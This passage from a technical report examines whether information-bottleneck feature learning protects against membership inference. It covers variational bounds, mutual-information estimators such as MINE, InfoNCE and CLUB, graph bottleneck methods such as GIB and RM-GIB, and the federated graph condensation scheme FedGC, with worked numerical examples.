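Earlier researchers could solve this by linear programming when the limit *R* was too loose to restrict the features. Zhong and colleagues add an algorithm for cases where *R* does restrict them, and prove that the algorithm converges to an approximate solution. The proof does not guarantee the best possible features, and the method needs a known distribution over a finite set of values.

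One test used an artificial record with four equally likely values, grouped into two pairs. The private variable reveals only which pair the value belongs to. The probability of a positive label is 40% or 20% for the two values in the first pair, and 30% or 10% for those in the second. A feature that gives the position within the pair, but not the pair itself, is independent of the private variable. It contains 0.039 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.050 bits for the whole record, so perfect privacy loses about a fifth of the information about the label. Over most of the tested range, ordinary bottleneck algorithms leaked about as much information about the private variable as they preserved about the label.

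The loss of utility can be much larger. If the private variable is the first bit of the three-bit record, a perfectly private feature has no utility, because the label depends only on that bit. Both methods also assume that the secret is a property of the individual, such as a diagnosis, whereas membership is a fact about the dataset.

### Why compression might hide membership

Dai and colleagues argue that the ordinary bottleneck protects membership indirectly, by reducing overfitting. They split the information that the features contain about the record into two parts:

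$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;Y)+I(Z;X\mid Y)$$

The second part is the information about the record that the label does not account for. It cannot be negative, so I(Z;X) is at least I(Z;Y), and capping I(Z;X) also caps I(Z;Y). In training, both quantities refer to the members' data, so the cap limits how closely the features can fit the members' labels.

Dai and colleagues expect a classifier with an information bottleneck, which limits how much its features retain about the input, to fit the labels less closely than an ordinary classifier. Its predictions for members and non-members would then be more similar, making a membership attack less effective. They add that this argument is weaker when few records have labels.

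Yan and colleagues give a simpler reason for using the bottleneck in FedGC, which is that sufficient but minimal features preserve the utility of the original features and contain less private information. This is plausible for private details unrelated to the label. For membership, the argument depends on the link between compression and overfitting.

### Does the cap reduce overfitting?

The inequality is correct, but it does not by itself imply a smaller gap between members and non-members. A cap on I(Z;X) restricts the fit to the labels only if the cap is tight. In the three-bit example, dropping the two irrelevant bits lowers I(Z;X) from 3 to 1 but leaves I(Z;Y) at 0.531. By this argument, dropping those bits does not help against membership inference, because compression helps only when it also reduces utility.

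Real labels also carry much less information than it takes to identify a training record. The usual training set for Cora has 140 labelled documents in seven equally common classes. Specifying a document's class takes 2.8 bits, while identifying the document itself takes 7.1 bits. An encoder could therefore discard 60% of the information that distinguishes these documents and still reproduce every training label.

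In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) give the extreme example of an encoder that looks up each training record and outputs its label. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the output contains 1 bit of information about the training records, which is all that is needed to predict their labels. The output is therefore sufficient and minimal on the training data, yet on new records the encoder may do no better than guessing. An attacker who can run the encoder and knows people's true labels could flag everyone whose label matches the output, which would catch every member and only about half of the non-members.

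Raising γ does not rule out this encoder. Suppose each three-bit record also has a unique patient number, so the encoder can look up labels. On the training data, the copied label scores −1 + γ and the first bit scores about −0.531 + γ. The copied label scores better at every γ because it fits better and incurs the same penalty. More generally, if no two training records are identical and the encoder can be any function, copying the labels is optimal for every γ below 1. No feature can contain more information about the label than the label itself, and none can provide that much information with a smaller penalty. The cap that Dai and colleagues rely on then has no effect until γ reaches 1, when releasing nothing scores just as well.

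Real encoders seldom behave like this, because a neural network of limited size, trained with added noise, cannot easily store an arbitrary list of labels. These restrictions are not part of the objective, so if a bottlenecked model overfits less, the improvement may be partly due to the network, the noise or the variational bounds that make training possible.

*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2024) collects further reasons to doubt that I(Z;X) measures how well a model generalises. Any reversible transformation of the features leaves I(Z;X) unchanged, so it does not favour simple features over convoluted ones. In some experiments, generalisation depended instead on whether the features formed a few tight clusters. Earlier mathematical guarantees also offer little help, since they require enough data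 to observe even the rarest possible record many times, according to calculations by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues. A table with 30 independent yes-or-no columns has more than a billion possible records.

### What a valid guarantee requires

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a guarantee that does cover encoders trained on the same data as the classifier. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between the average loss on new records and on the *n* training records is at most of the order of

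$$\sqrt{\frac{I(Z;X\mid Y)+I(\text{encoder};\text{training set})+1}{n}}$$

The first term is the information that the features hold about the record beyond its label. This supports compression better than the argument from the cap does, because dropping the two irrelevant bits now counts, reducing the term from 2.469 to 0.469. The second term is the information that the trained encoder contains about its training set, which the bottleneck objective does not penalise. The encoder that copies labels has stored about one bit for each training record, so the second term is about as large as *n* and the guarantee correctly becomes useless.

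Kawaguchi and colleagues experimented with a range of architectures and found that models with less superfluous information in their hidden layers often generalised better. They conclude that compression is one way to control overfitting but is not necessary. This contradicts *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), which concluded that generalisation requires compression.

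A hospital can remove the second term by training the encoder on other people's records, such as a public dataset. The encoder then contains no information about the patients whose features the hospital shares. This requires public data that resemble the hospital's, and the shared features still come from the patients' own records. In FedGC, each hospital trains its encoder on its own graph, so the second term remains.

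Even a small gap would not prove that membership is safe, because the gap is an average over records and describes a classifier trained under the bottleneck. The recipient of the shared features may use a different classifier.

Sefidgaran and colleagues base their guarantee on a different quantity, which is closer to the question of membership. They take the features of the training records and of an equal number of new records, and measure how far their joint distribution is from one that treats the two groups alike. This divergence can be small only if swapping training records for new ones barely changes the distribution of the features. The standard bottleneck penalty measures how much the features reveal about each record, whether or not that record was in the training set, and does not compare the two groups.

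## How is the objective turned into a feature extractor that can be trained?

For real data, nobody can compute either of the two mutual informations in the objective. Both depend on distributions that combine the encoder with facts about the whole population:

$$p(z)=\int p(z\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx,\qquad p(y\mid z)=\frac{1}{p(z)}\int p(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The data holder designs the encoder p(z|x) but doesn't know how common each possible record is or the true probability of each label given a record. Even with that knowledge, the objective's integrals would usually be intractable because they run over every possible record. They can be computed when the variables are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian, but few tables or graphs fit either description.

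*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces the two unknown distributions with ones that a computer can evaluate. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the objective, up to a constant, and ordinary neural-network training can minimise it. FedGC uses the same bounds and adds each node's neighbours to the encoder's input.

### The label term becomes cross-entropy

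Let q(y|z) be a classifier that predicts the label from the features. It stands in for the unknown p(y|z):

$$\begin{aligned}
I(Z;Y)&=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y)}\right]\\
&=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y\mid z)\right]\\
&=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y\mid z)\right]+\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,q(y\mid z)\bigr)\\
&\ge H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y\mid z)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

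The first line is the definition of mutual information. The second splits the logarithm and uses the fact that the average of −log p(y) is the entropy of the labels. The third replaces the true conditional distribution of the labels with the classifier's and adds a KL divergence to keep the two sides equal. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the mutual information.

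The entropy H(Y) does not depend on the encoder, so training can ignore it. The remaining term, with its sign reversed, is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

In the three-bit example, the first bit contains 0.531 bits of information about the label because it matches the label 90% of the time. If the classifier instead gives the match a probability of 80%, its cross-entropy is 0.522 bits and the bound is 0.478 bits. The 0.053-bit gap between the information and the bound is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's.

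### The compression term becomes a penalty

For the compression term, the data holder picks a fixed distribution q(z), called the prior, to stand in for p(z):

$$\begin{aligned}
I(Z;X)&=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right]\\
&=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)\bigr)\\
&\le \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

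This time, the dropped KL divergence had a minus sign, so the result is an upper bound. It is the average divergence between the distribution of one record's features and the prior. Replacing the averages over the population with averages over *N* training records gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x_n)}\bigl[-\log q(y_n\mid z)\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(z\mid x_n)\,\|\,q(z)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

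Alemi and colleagues write β for γ, while *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) attaches β to the cross-entropy.

The bounds apply to the population, but the loss is computed only on the training records, so an encoder that copies their labels still achieves a low loss. To estimate the bounds for the population, the data holder must compute both averages on records not used in training.

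### One training step on a table row

The usual encoder is Gaussian. For each feature, a neural network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the feature is a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The usual prior is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for one feature is then

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

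in nats, and the penalties for separate features add up. A feature with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 costs 0.82 nats. One with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.9 is almost indistinguishable from the prior and costs 0.03. The penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

Alemi and colleagues experimented on images, but a table needs only one extra step, turning each row into numbers. Suppose a hospital predicts readmission from age and type of admission, using two features.

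1. **Prepare the row.** The patient is 70, the average age is 50 and the standard deviation is 20, so age becomes 1. The categorical column has three possible values, and "emergency" becomes (1, 0, 0).
2. **Encode.** The network turns these four numbers into two means, 1 and 0.2, and two spreads, 0.5 and 0.9. A function such as ln(1 + eᵃ) keeps the spreads positive.
3. **Sample.** The computer draws standard normal noise ε, say −0.6 and 0.5, and sets z = μ + σε. The features are 0.7 and 0.65.
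4. **Classify.** From these features the classifier gives an 80% probability of readmission. The patient did return, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats.
5. **Add the penalty.** The two features cost 0.85 nats together. With γ = 0.01, the total loss is 0.223 + 0.0085 = 0.232.
6. **Update.** The computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the encoder and the classifier to reduce it.

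Each update averages the loss over a batch of records. Alemi and colleagues used batches of 100 images and went through the training set 200 times.

The formula in step 3 is the reparameterisation trick. A computer cannot differentiate a random draw with respect to the mean and spread that produced it. The trick moves the randomness into ε, which does not depend on the network, so z becomes an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ. In the example, raising the first mean by 0.01 raises the feature by 0.01, and raising its spread by 0.01 lowers the feature by 0.006.

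The two parts of the loss conflict. For the first feature, a smaller mean and a larger spread would reduce the penalty and make this patient look more like everyone else. If the classifier needs the feature, the same changes would increase the cross-entropy.

### How loose the penalty is

The penalty can be much larger than the information it bounds. If every patient's feature had μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the feature would reveal nothing about anyone, yet the penalty would be 0.82 nats because the feature's distribution differs from the prior. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, criticise the standard normal prior for this reason, saying that it gives heavily biased estimates. Overestimating the information errs on the safe side for privacy, but it can reduce utility because the encoder may discard information just to match the prior.

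The prior can also depend on the label. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the conditional entropy bottleneck, which learns a separate distribution of features for each label. The encoder's average divergence from these distributions is an upper bound on I(Z;X|Y), the surplus information in Kawaguchi and colleagues' guarantee, so the encoder is not penalised for revealing the label.

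Alemi and colleagues also show in an appendix that the average penalty over the training records limits how much a feature vector reveals about which record it came from. Picking out one of 1,000 patients takes 6.9 nats of information. If the average penalty is 2 nats, someone who has all 1,000 original records and sees one released row still lacks at least 4.9 nats on average, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among 135 equally likely patients. This limits how well an attacker can match rows to known members, but it does not show whether the attacker could tell members from non-members.

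The penalty, like mutual information, is an average, so it can be low even when one person is exposed. But computing this average requires a penalty for each record, so the data holder can check the largest ones before releasing anything.

### Estimators that compare true and shuffled pairs

Other estimators avoid the prior by comparing each record's features with those of other records. Some bound the mutual information from above and others from below.

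| Estimator | What it requires | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A trained classifier | Lower |
| MINE | A trained scoring network | Lower |
| InfoNCE | A trained scoring network and batches of *N* records | Lower, never above ln *N* |
| KL penalty | The encoder's distribution and a prior | Upper |
| CLUB | The encoder's distribution | Upper |
| CLUB with a learned distribution | A network that imitates the encoder's distribution | Not guaranteed |

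*MINE* (2018) trains a network *T* to give high scores to true pairs of a record and its features, and low scores to pairs made by shuffling the features among records:

$$I(Z;X)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\left[T(x,z)\right]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\left[e^{T(x,z)}\right]$$

If the features reveal nothing about the record, true and shuffled pairs look the same, and the best possible score difference is zero. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Researchers still use it; for example, *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies it in an information-bottleneck method for robots.

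InfoNCE also trains a scoring network, but the network's task is to identify which of the *N* records in a batch a given set of features came from. The estimate is ln *N* minus the network's cross-entropy on this task. It therefore can't exceed ln *N*, which is about 4.85 nats for a batch of 128 records, however much the features reveal.

A lower bound suits the label term because training maximises that information. If the bound rises to 0.5 bits, the features contain at least 0.5 bits about the label. A lower bound is unsafe for the compression term, which training minimises. An estimate of 0.5 bits there could mean 0.5 bits of leakage or 50, since the scoring network may have failed to detect the rest. Worse, the encoder can learn to lower the estimate without reducing leakage, by storing information about the record in a form the network fails to detect.

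### When CLUB stops being an upper bound

CLUB, the estimator that Cheng and colleagues propose, asks how much more likely a set of features is under the record it came from than under a randomly chosen one:

$$I(Z;X)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\left[\log p(z\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\left[\log p(z\mid x)\right]$$

CLUB is an upper bound on the mutual information because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. When every patient's features have the same distribution, CLUB correctly gives zero, where the KL penalty gave 0.82 nats. But CLUB can also be much looser than the KL penalty. Suppose there are only two records, equally common, whose features have means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The record can be identified from its features, so the mutual information is about 0.69 nats. The KL penalty is 2.3 nats and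 CLUB is 100.

A data holder who built the encoder knows p(z|x) and can use this formula. When the conditional distribution is unknown, for instance because the aim is to hide a private attribute that was never an input to the encoder, Cheng and colleagues train a network q to approximate it. They prove that the estimate is still an upper bound if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the true pairs as to the shuffled ones. Otherwise the estimate differs from the true value by less than q's error, which is useful only if that error is small. If q has learned nothing, it gives true and shuffled pairs the same average score, so the estimate is zero whatever the true value.

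*Privacy-Preserving Representation Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the learned version to hide links between nodes. One network is trained to infer links from the features, while the encoder is trained to make that inference fail. On Cora, with a standard GNN, the AUC for inferring links fell from 82.7% to 49.9%, while node classification accuracy fell only from 81.6% to 79.7%.

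The attacker in these results is the network that the encoder was trained against. For one of the three GNN architectures, the attacker's AUC was exactly 50.00% on all three datasets, which is what a network would produce if it gave every pair of nodes the same score. The attacker may therefore have stopped working while the features still contained information about the links. A new attacker trained on the finished features would be a better test, both here and for any other defence that uses adversarial training to hide membership.

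Cheng and colleagues also compared the estimators inside an information bottleneck, on images of handwritten digits. The test error was 1.13% with the KL penalty, 1.17% with MINE, 1.24% with InfoNCE and 1.06% with the best version of CLUB. The KL penalty and CLUB therefore differed by seven images in 10,000. They tried a leave-one-out estimator that replaces the prior with the average encoder distribution of the other records, which they credit to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), but training was unstable and failed. The comparison measured only accuracy. MINE, a lower bound, did nearly as well as the upper bounds, so good accuracy doesn't show that an estimator has limited the information in the features.

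### Why samples cannot reveal a large leak

A better scoring network would not fully solve the problem with lower bounds. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit on any method that computes a lower bound from *N* samples alone and is right at least 99% of the time for any distribution. If *N* is at least 50, such a method returns at most 2 ln *N* + 5 nats in at least 96% of cases. This limit is 18.8 nats with 1,000 patients and 32.6 nats with a million.

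In MINE's formula, for example, the average over shuffled pairs involves exponentials, so one rare pair with a very high score can dominate it. A pair with a probability of one in *N* has at least a 25% chance of not appearing among *N* samples. A trustworthy lower bound has to allow for such unseen pairs, so it cannot exceed ln *N* nats.

McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information they could calculate. Each training step used 128 samples, and they tuned every estimator to match the true value as closely as possible. The values are in nats.

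| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The last column shows the paper's own method, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It was much more accurate, but its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The theorem does not apply to the KL penalty, because the penalty is an upper bound and uses the encoder's known distribution. But the theorem does make a loose penalty hard to interpret. If the penalty is 100 nats, the data holder cannot expect a lower bound estimated from samples to show whether the true mutual information is 20 or 90.

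### Width, prior and compression weight

The width of *Z* is the number of features per record. Width alone does not limit the information in *Z*, because even a single number can identify every patient if its spread is tiny. A wide *Z* adds no information if the encoder leaves the unneeded features at μ = 0 and σ = 1. On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got better results with 256 features than with two, and the narrow version had a larger gap between training and test performance. Yan and colleagues make *Z* as wide as the original features, which is 1,433 numbers per document in Cora. At that width, even 0.03 nats per feature would total 43 nats per document, although it takes only 4.9 to pick out one of Cora's 140 training documents.

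Most systems, including FedGC, keep the standard normal prior because it makes the penalty easy to compute. Alemi and colleagues suggested more flexible priors as future work.

The usable range of the compression weight γ depends on the data. On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got their best results with γ between 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.001, the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. Above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the features no longer held the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. At very small values of γ, the spreads shrank towards zero and the network overfitted.

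Choosing γ for accuracy does not necessarily give much privacy. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy was highest at γ = 0.01, at 80.1% compared with 78.9% at γ = 0. The penalty fell from over 10,000 bits to about 45, but 20 bits are enough to single out one photograph in a million. The bound therefore does not rule out features that identify every training image. A data holder who wants it to do so needs a larger γ and may have to accept lower accuracy.

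### Releasing a sample or the mean

After training, the data holder can release either the noisy sample z or the mean μ. Many would prefer the mean because it has no noise and is therefore the same every time. Alemi and colleagues set the spreads to zero when evaluating their trained models and saw no noticeable effect on the results, so checking accuracy would not reveal a reason to avoid releasing the mean.

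Releasing the sample protects privacy better than releasing the mean, because the penalty limits only the information in the sample. Suppose two patients have means of 0.20 and 0.21 on a feature with a spread of 0.9. An attacker who has the encoder and sees a sample from one of them can guess which one with 50.2% accuracy. With 256 such features, the accuracy rises to only 53.5%. If the hospital releases the means instead, the attacker can run both patients' records through the encoder and see which one matches exactly.

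Releasing several samples per patient also weakens the protection, because a recipient can average them to reduce the noise. Twelve independent samples can reveal up to twelve times as much information as the penalty allows for one. A hospital that shares its data repeatedly should therefore store one sample per patient and reuse it.

FedGC keeps the noise in the features rather than using their means. In every training round, each hospital draws a new set of features, and it stores the set that performs best on validation data. The bound strictly covers a random draw and not the best of many, because the selection makes the noise depend slightly on the data. The effect on any one patient is probably small, because the hospital selects a whole set of features at once. Yan and colleagues do not report how the attack would perform if the hospitals used the means.

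## How is a graph compressed before it is shared?

An encoder for a table can treat every row separately, but a graph also has links through which one patient's record affects what a model predicts for another. Some graph versions of the information bottleneck compress only the nodes' features, while others also limit which neighbours a model may use. FedGC compresses only the features, then condenses the graphs of several hospitals into one.

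### Why graphs are harder than tables

The variational loss averages over records on the assumption that they are independent. A hospital with a table of 1,000 unrelated patients can estimate the two bounds from 1,000 separate observations, but a network of 1,000 connected patients is closer to one large observation, because each patient's features and label may depend on everyone else's.

*Graph Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) makes the problem manageable by assuming local dependence, which means that once the data on everyone within a few links of a patient are known, the rest of the network adds no information about that patient. This assumption is plausible for an infection that spreads by contact, but it fails if an unrecorded cause, such as contaminated water, affects distant patients at the same time.

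Links also carry information. If most of a patient's contacts have the same disease, hiding the patient's diagnosis achieves little while the links remain. A link is either present or absent, so training can't adjust it by small amounts as it does with a feature.

Scarce labels are a further problem, because the bottleneck can learn what is relevant only from labelled nodes. Dai and colleagues argue that a model trained with few labels predicts unlabelled nodes poorly, which leaves a gap that a membership attack can exploit even if the bottleneck limits the fit to labelled nodes. They added a bottleneck to an ordinary GNN on Cora and varied the share of labelled nodes from 2% to 8%. The bottleneck weakened the attack at every level, but the attack remained very effective when labels were scarcest.

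### Limiting both features and links

Wu and colleagues' method, Graph Information Bottleneck, penalises information from both sources. In each layer of the GNN, the model first samples some of a node's neighbours at random, then adds up their features and draws new features from a normal distribution. The bound on the total information has a separate penalty for each of these operations:

$$I(\text{graph};Z)\;\le\;\sum_{l\in S_A}\mathrm{AIB}^{(l)}+\sum_{l\in S_X}\mathrm{XIB}^{(l)}$$

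Here *Z* is the final set of node features, AIB is the penalty on the links sampled in layer *l*, and XIB is the penalty on the features drawn there. Both are average KL divergences from a prior, like the penalty for a table. The designer needs to penalise only the features at one layer and the links at all later layers, because after that layer new information about the graph can enter only through the links.

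Suppose a patient has four neighbours. In one version of the method, GIB-Cat, the model draws a fixed number of neighbours, with probabilities calculated from their features. The penalty is zero if the probabilities are equal, and 0.45 nats per draw if one neighbour has a probability of 70% and the others have 10% each. In the other version, GIB-Bern, the model keeps or drops each neighbour separately. Both versions use a mixture of normal distributions as the prior for the features, and training fits the mixture to the data.

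Wu and colleagues aimed for accurate and robust prediction, not membership privacy. They tested the method under adversarial attacks, in which an attacker adds false links or alters features to cause wrong predictions. It improved accuracy under these attacks by up to 34%, although they had not designed it specifically to resist them.

### RM-GIB: adding membership privacy

Dai and colleagues extended the idea to membership inference with RM-GIB (Robust and Membership Privacy-Preserving Graph Information Bottleneck). It compresses a node's attributes and its list of neighbours separately, with a penalty for each, and the two penalties together bound the information retained from both.

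RM-GIB encodes a node's own attributes in the same way as the table encoder described earlier, using Gaussian features and a KL penalty.

**Neighbours.** A second network turns each person's attributes into a vector *h*. The probability of keeping neighbour *u* depends on how well *u*'s vector matches the patient's:

$$p_u=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_u\cdot h}}$$

If the product of the two vectors is 2.2, the model keeps the neighbour 90% of the time. The designer also chooses a prior probability *r*, and each neighbour costs

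$$p_u\ln\frac{p_u}{r}+(1-p_u)\ln\frac{1-p_u}{1-r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, the penalty is zero for a keep probability of 50%, 0.02 nats for 60% and 0.37 nats for 90%. It is also 0.37 nats for 10%, so at this setting the penalty discourages the model from consistently keeping or dropping a neighbour but does not favour dropping. With *r* = 0.1, the penalty for a keep probability of 90% rises to 1.76 nats, and dropping is favoured.

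Training cannot work backwards through a yes-or-no draw, so RM-GIB uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the draw with a random number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the keep probability. A GNN then predicts the label from the compressed attributes of the patient and the remaining neighbours.

**Self-supervision.** A few labels are not enough to teach the model which neighbours are useful, so RM-GIB adds a training signal that needs no labels. A separate network learns to give high scores to linked pairs of nodes and low scores to random pairs, much as MINE does with true and shuffled pairs. RM-GIB treats neighbours whose score falls below a threshold as noise and trains the neighbour network to drop them and keep the rest. The full loss is

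$$\mathcal{L}=\text{cross-entropy}+\gamma\,(\text{attribute penalty}+\text{neighbour penalty})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

Dai and colleagues write β where this report writes γ, and γ where it writes λ. The last two parts of the loss can conflict, because self-supervision pushes the keep probabilities towards 0 or 1 while the neighbour penalty pulls them towards *r*. Dai and colleagues found that changing the weight of self-supervision affected accuracy on tampered graphs but had a negligible effect on membership privacy.

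RM-GIB's more important addition for defending against membership inference is a second round of training. The model first trains on the true labels and predicts a label for every unlabelled node. It then trains again on the whole graph, treating these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as true. In the version of Cora used here, this expands the training set from about 50 nodes to all 2,485.

Dai and colleagues expect this to help because the model becomes more confident about unlabelled nodes, so its predictions for them look more like those for labelled ones. They also expect the encoder to generalise better because it learns from many more examples.

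The first reason depends on their definition of a member as a node whose label the model trained on. Retraining adds the non-members to the training set, so the model fits both groups. The same step could harm a patient who wants to hide being in the graph at all, since the model now fits everyone in the graph and its outputs for them may differ from its outputs for outsiders.

RM-GIB protects a model that outsiders can query. Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the predicted probabilities. The model chooses neighbours at random and adds noise to the features internally, and the data holder keeps the model, so a hospital that wants to share the data itself needs a different design.

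### What each participant in FedGC sees

In FedGC, several hospitals hold separate parts of one patient network, and a central server coordinates them. No patient belongs to two hospitals. If patients at two hospitals are linked, both hospitals know about the link. Yan and colleagues assume the server is honest but curious, meaning it follows the procedure but tries to infer who the members are.

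Much of the communication consists of gradients. A gradient lists how the loss would change if each weight in a model rose slightly. The table shows what leaves each hospital.

| Step | The server receives | Other hospitals receive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neighbour sums | Encrypted sums | Decrypted totals | Original features |
| 2. Class counts | Number of labelled patients in each class | Nothing | Original labels |
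| 3. Labelling model | Each hospital's gradients and the model | The model | Original features and labels |
| 4. Pseudo-labels | Nothing | Nothing | Labelling model |
| 5. Feature encoding | Nothing | Nothing | Original features and pseudo-labels |
| 6. Class gradients | Each hospital's gradients for each class | Nothing | Transformed features |
| 7. Gradient matching | The condensed graph as it develops | The finished condensed graph | Class gradients |

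The bottleneck comes in only at step 5, so it doesn't limit what the hospitals reveal in the first three steps.

### Steps 1 to 4: preparing the hospitals' graphs

A GNN uses the features of a patient's neighbours, some of whom may be at another hospital. FedGC borrows its solution from *FedGCN*, in which Yao, Jin and colleagues (2022) observed that a GNN needs only the weighted sum of the neighbours' features, not each person's record. This sum does not change during training, so the hospitals have to exchange it only once.

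The exchange uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. The hospitals first agree on a pair of keys. Each then adds up the features of the relevant neighbours it holds, encrypts the result and sends it to the server. The server adds the encrypted sums and returns the total, which the hospitals can decrypt. For a two-layer GNN, they do the same for the neighbours' neighbours.

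If a patient at hospital A has two contacts at hospital B, hospital A can subtract its own contribution from the total and learn the weighted sum of the two contacts' records, but not either record. But if the patient has only one contact at B, hospital A learns that person's original record, apart from a scaling factor. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this case and suggest adding differential privacy, but Yan and colleagues do not include it in FedGC. The server could also decrypt every hospital's contribution if one hospital gave it the shared key.

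Yan and colleagues say the communication overhead is small because the exchange happens only once. Measurements in *FedGraph* (2024), a software library for training GNNs across several data holders, show that homomorphic encryption adds significant overhead to FedGCN.

In step 2, each hospital tells the server how many labelled patients it has in each class. The server uses the totals to give the synthetic nodes labels in the same proportions. A hospital's counts can be sensitive by themselves if it has only one or two patients with a rare disease.

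The hospitals then jointly train an ordinary GNN to supply pseudo-labels. In every round, each hospital calculates gradients on its own graph and uploads them to the server, which combines them, updates the model and sends it back. After training, each hospital uses the model to label its remaining patients, and these labels stay at the hospital.

The pseudo-labels are necessary because the encoder is large and each hospital has little data. In the Cora experiments, Yan and colleagues divided 140 labelled documents among ten holders, an average of 14 each. Each holder's encoder has about 6.2 million weights. RM-GIB obtains its pseudo-labels from a model with a bottleneck, but FedGC uses a model without one.

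This leaves a gap in the protection, because the server and all the hospitals end up with an ordinary GNN trained on members' original features, the kind of model that membership attacks exploit most directly. The server also sees each hospital's gradients. FedGCN encrypts both the gradients and the neighbour sums, but Yan and colleagues describe encrypting only the sums. Their membership attack targets the condensed graph, so it doesn't measure what the server could learn from the labelling model. Hospitals that distrust the server could train this model with differential privacy or on public data.

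### Step 5: encoding the features

Each hospital now trains its own encoder. For a patient with original features *x* and neighbours *N*, the objective is

$$\min\;-I(z,N;y)+\gamma\,I(z;x,N)$$

Unlike the objective for a table, the objective for a graph includes the neighbours in both terms. The first term lets the classifier use the neighbours' features, so *z* does not have to repeat information that they already provide. The second term also penalises *z* for revealing information about the neighbours.

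The encoder is a two-layer network followed by an averaging step:

$$h=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x),\qquad \hat z=\mathrm{AGGREGATE}(h,N)$$

In this formula, σ is a simple non-linear function, not a spread. If there are *d* original features, *h* contains 2*d* numbers. After averaging over the neighbourhood, the first *d* numbers become the means. The rest pass through ln(1 + eᵃ), which makes them positive, and become the spreads.

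For example, a patient might have two neighbours, with the averaging giving all three people equal weight. For one feature, the network's outputs for the mean are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the mean is 0.7. Its outputs for the spread are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.1 and give a spread of 0.74. The hospital draws the patient's new feature from a normal distribution with this mean and spread. The new feature therefore already mixes in the neighbours' records, whereas RM-GIB encodes a patient's attributes alone.

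Yan and colleagues leave the links unchanged because optimising features and links together would require too much computation from the hospitals. In FedGC, each hospital keeps the transformed features and the links, and shares only the condensed graph it calculates from them.

Hospitals that train their encoders separately could end up with incompatible features. One hospital's encoder might use a high value of the first feature to indicate readmission, while another's might use a low value. If the server combined their gradients, the two signals would partly cancel.

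To prevent this, every hospital uses the jointly trained labelling model as the classifier in its bottleneck and freezes its weights. Each encoder can reduce the cross-entropy only by producing features that this classifier classifies correctly, so all the hospitals have to use roughly the same coding. The encoders can still differ in ways that do not affect the classifier's predictions.

The frozen classifier also requires the same number of new features as original ones, because it was trained on the originals. This may work against privacy, since features that resemble the originals are an easy way to get correct classifications, and only the compression penalty discourages them.

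### Steps 6 and 7: building the condensed graph

The server builds the condensed graph by gradient matching. *Graph Condensation for Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapted this technique from images to graphs. If a synthetic graph always produces the same gradients as the real one, a model trained on it goes through the same updates and ends up with the same weights as one trained on the real graph.

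A few synthetic records can replace many real ones in training. For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts a patient's length of stay as *w* times a severity score. Two patients have scores of 1 and 3 and stayed for 1 and 2 days. If the loss is half the squared error, its average gradient is 5*w* − 3.5. One synthetic patient with a score of 2.24 and a stay of 1.57 days gives the same gradient as the two real patients at every value of *w*, so training on either dataset gives *w* = 0.7. The synthetic patient resembles neither real patient, but its values still depend on both.

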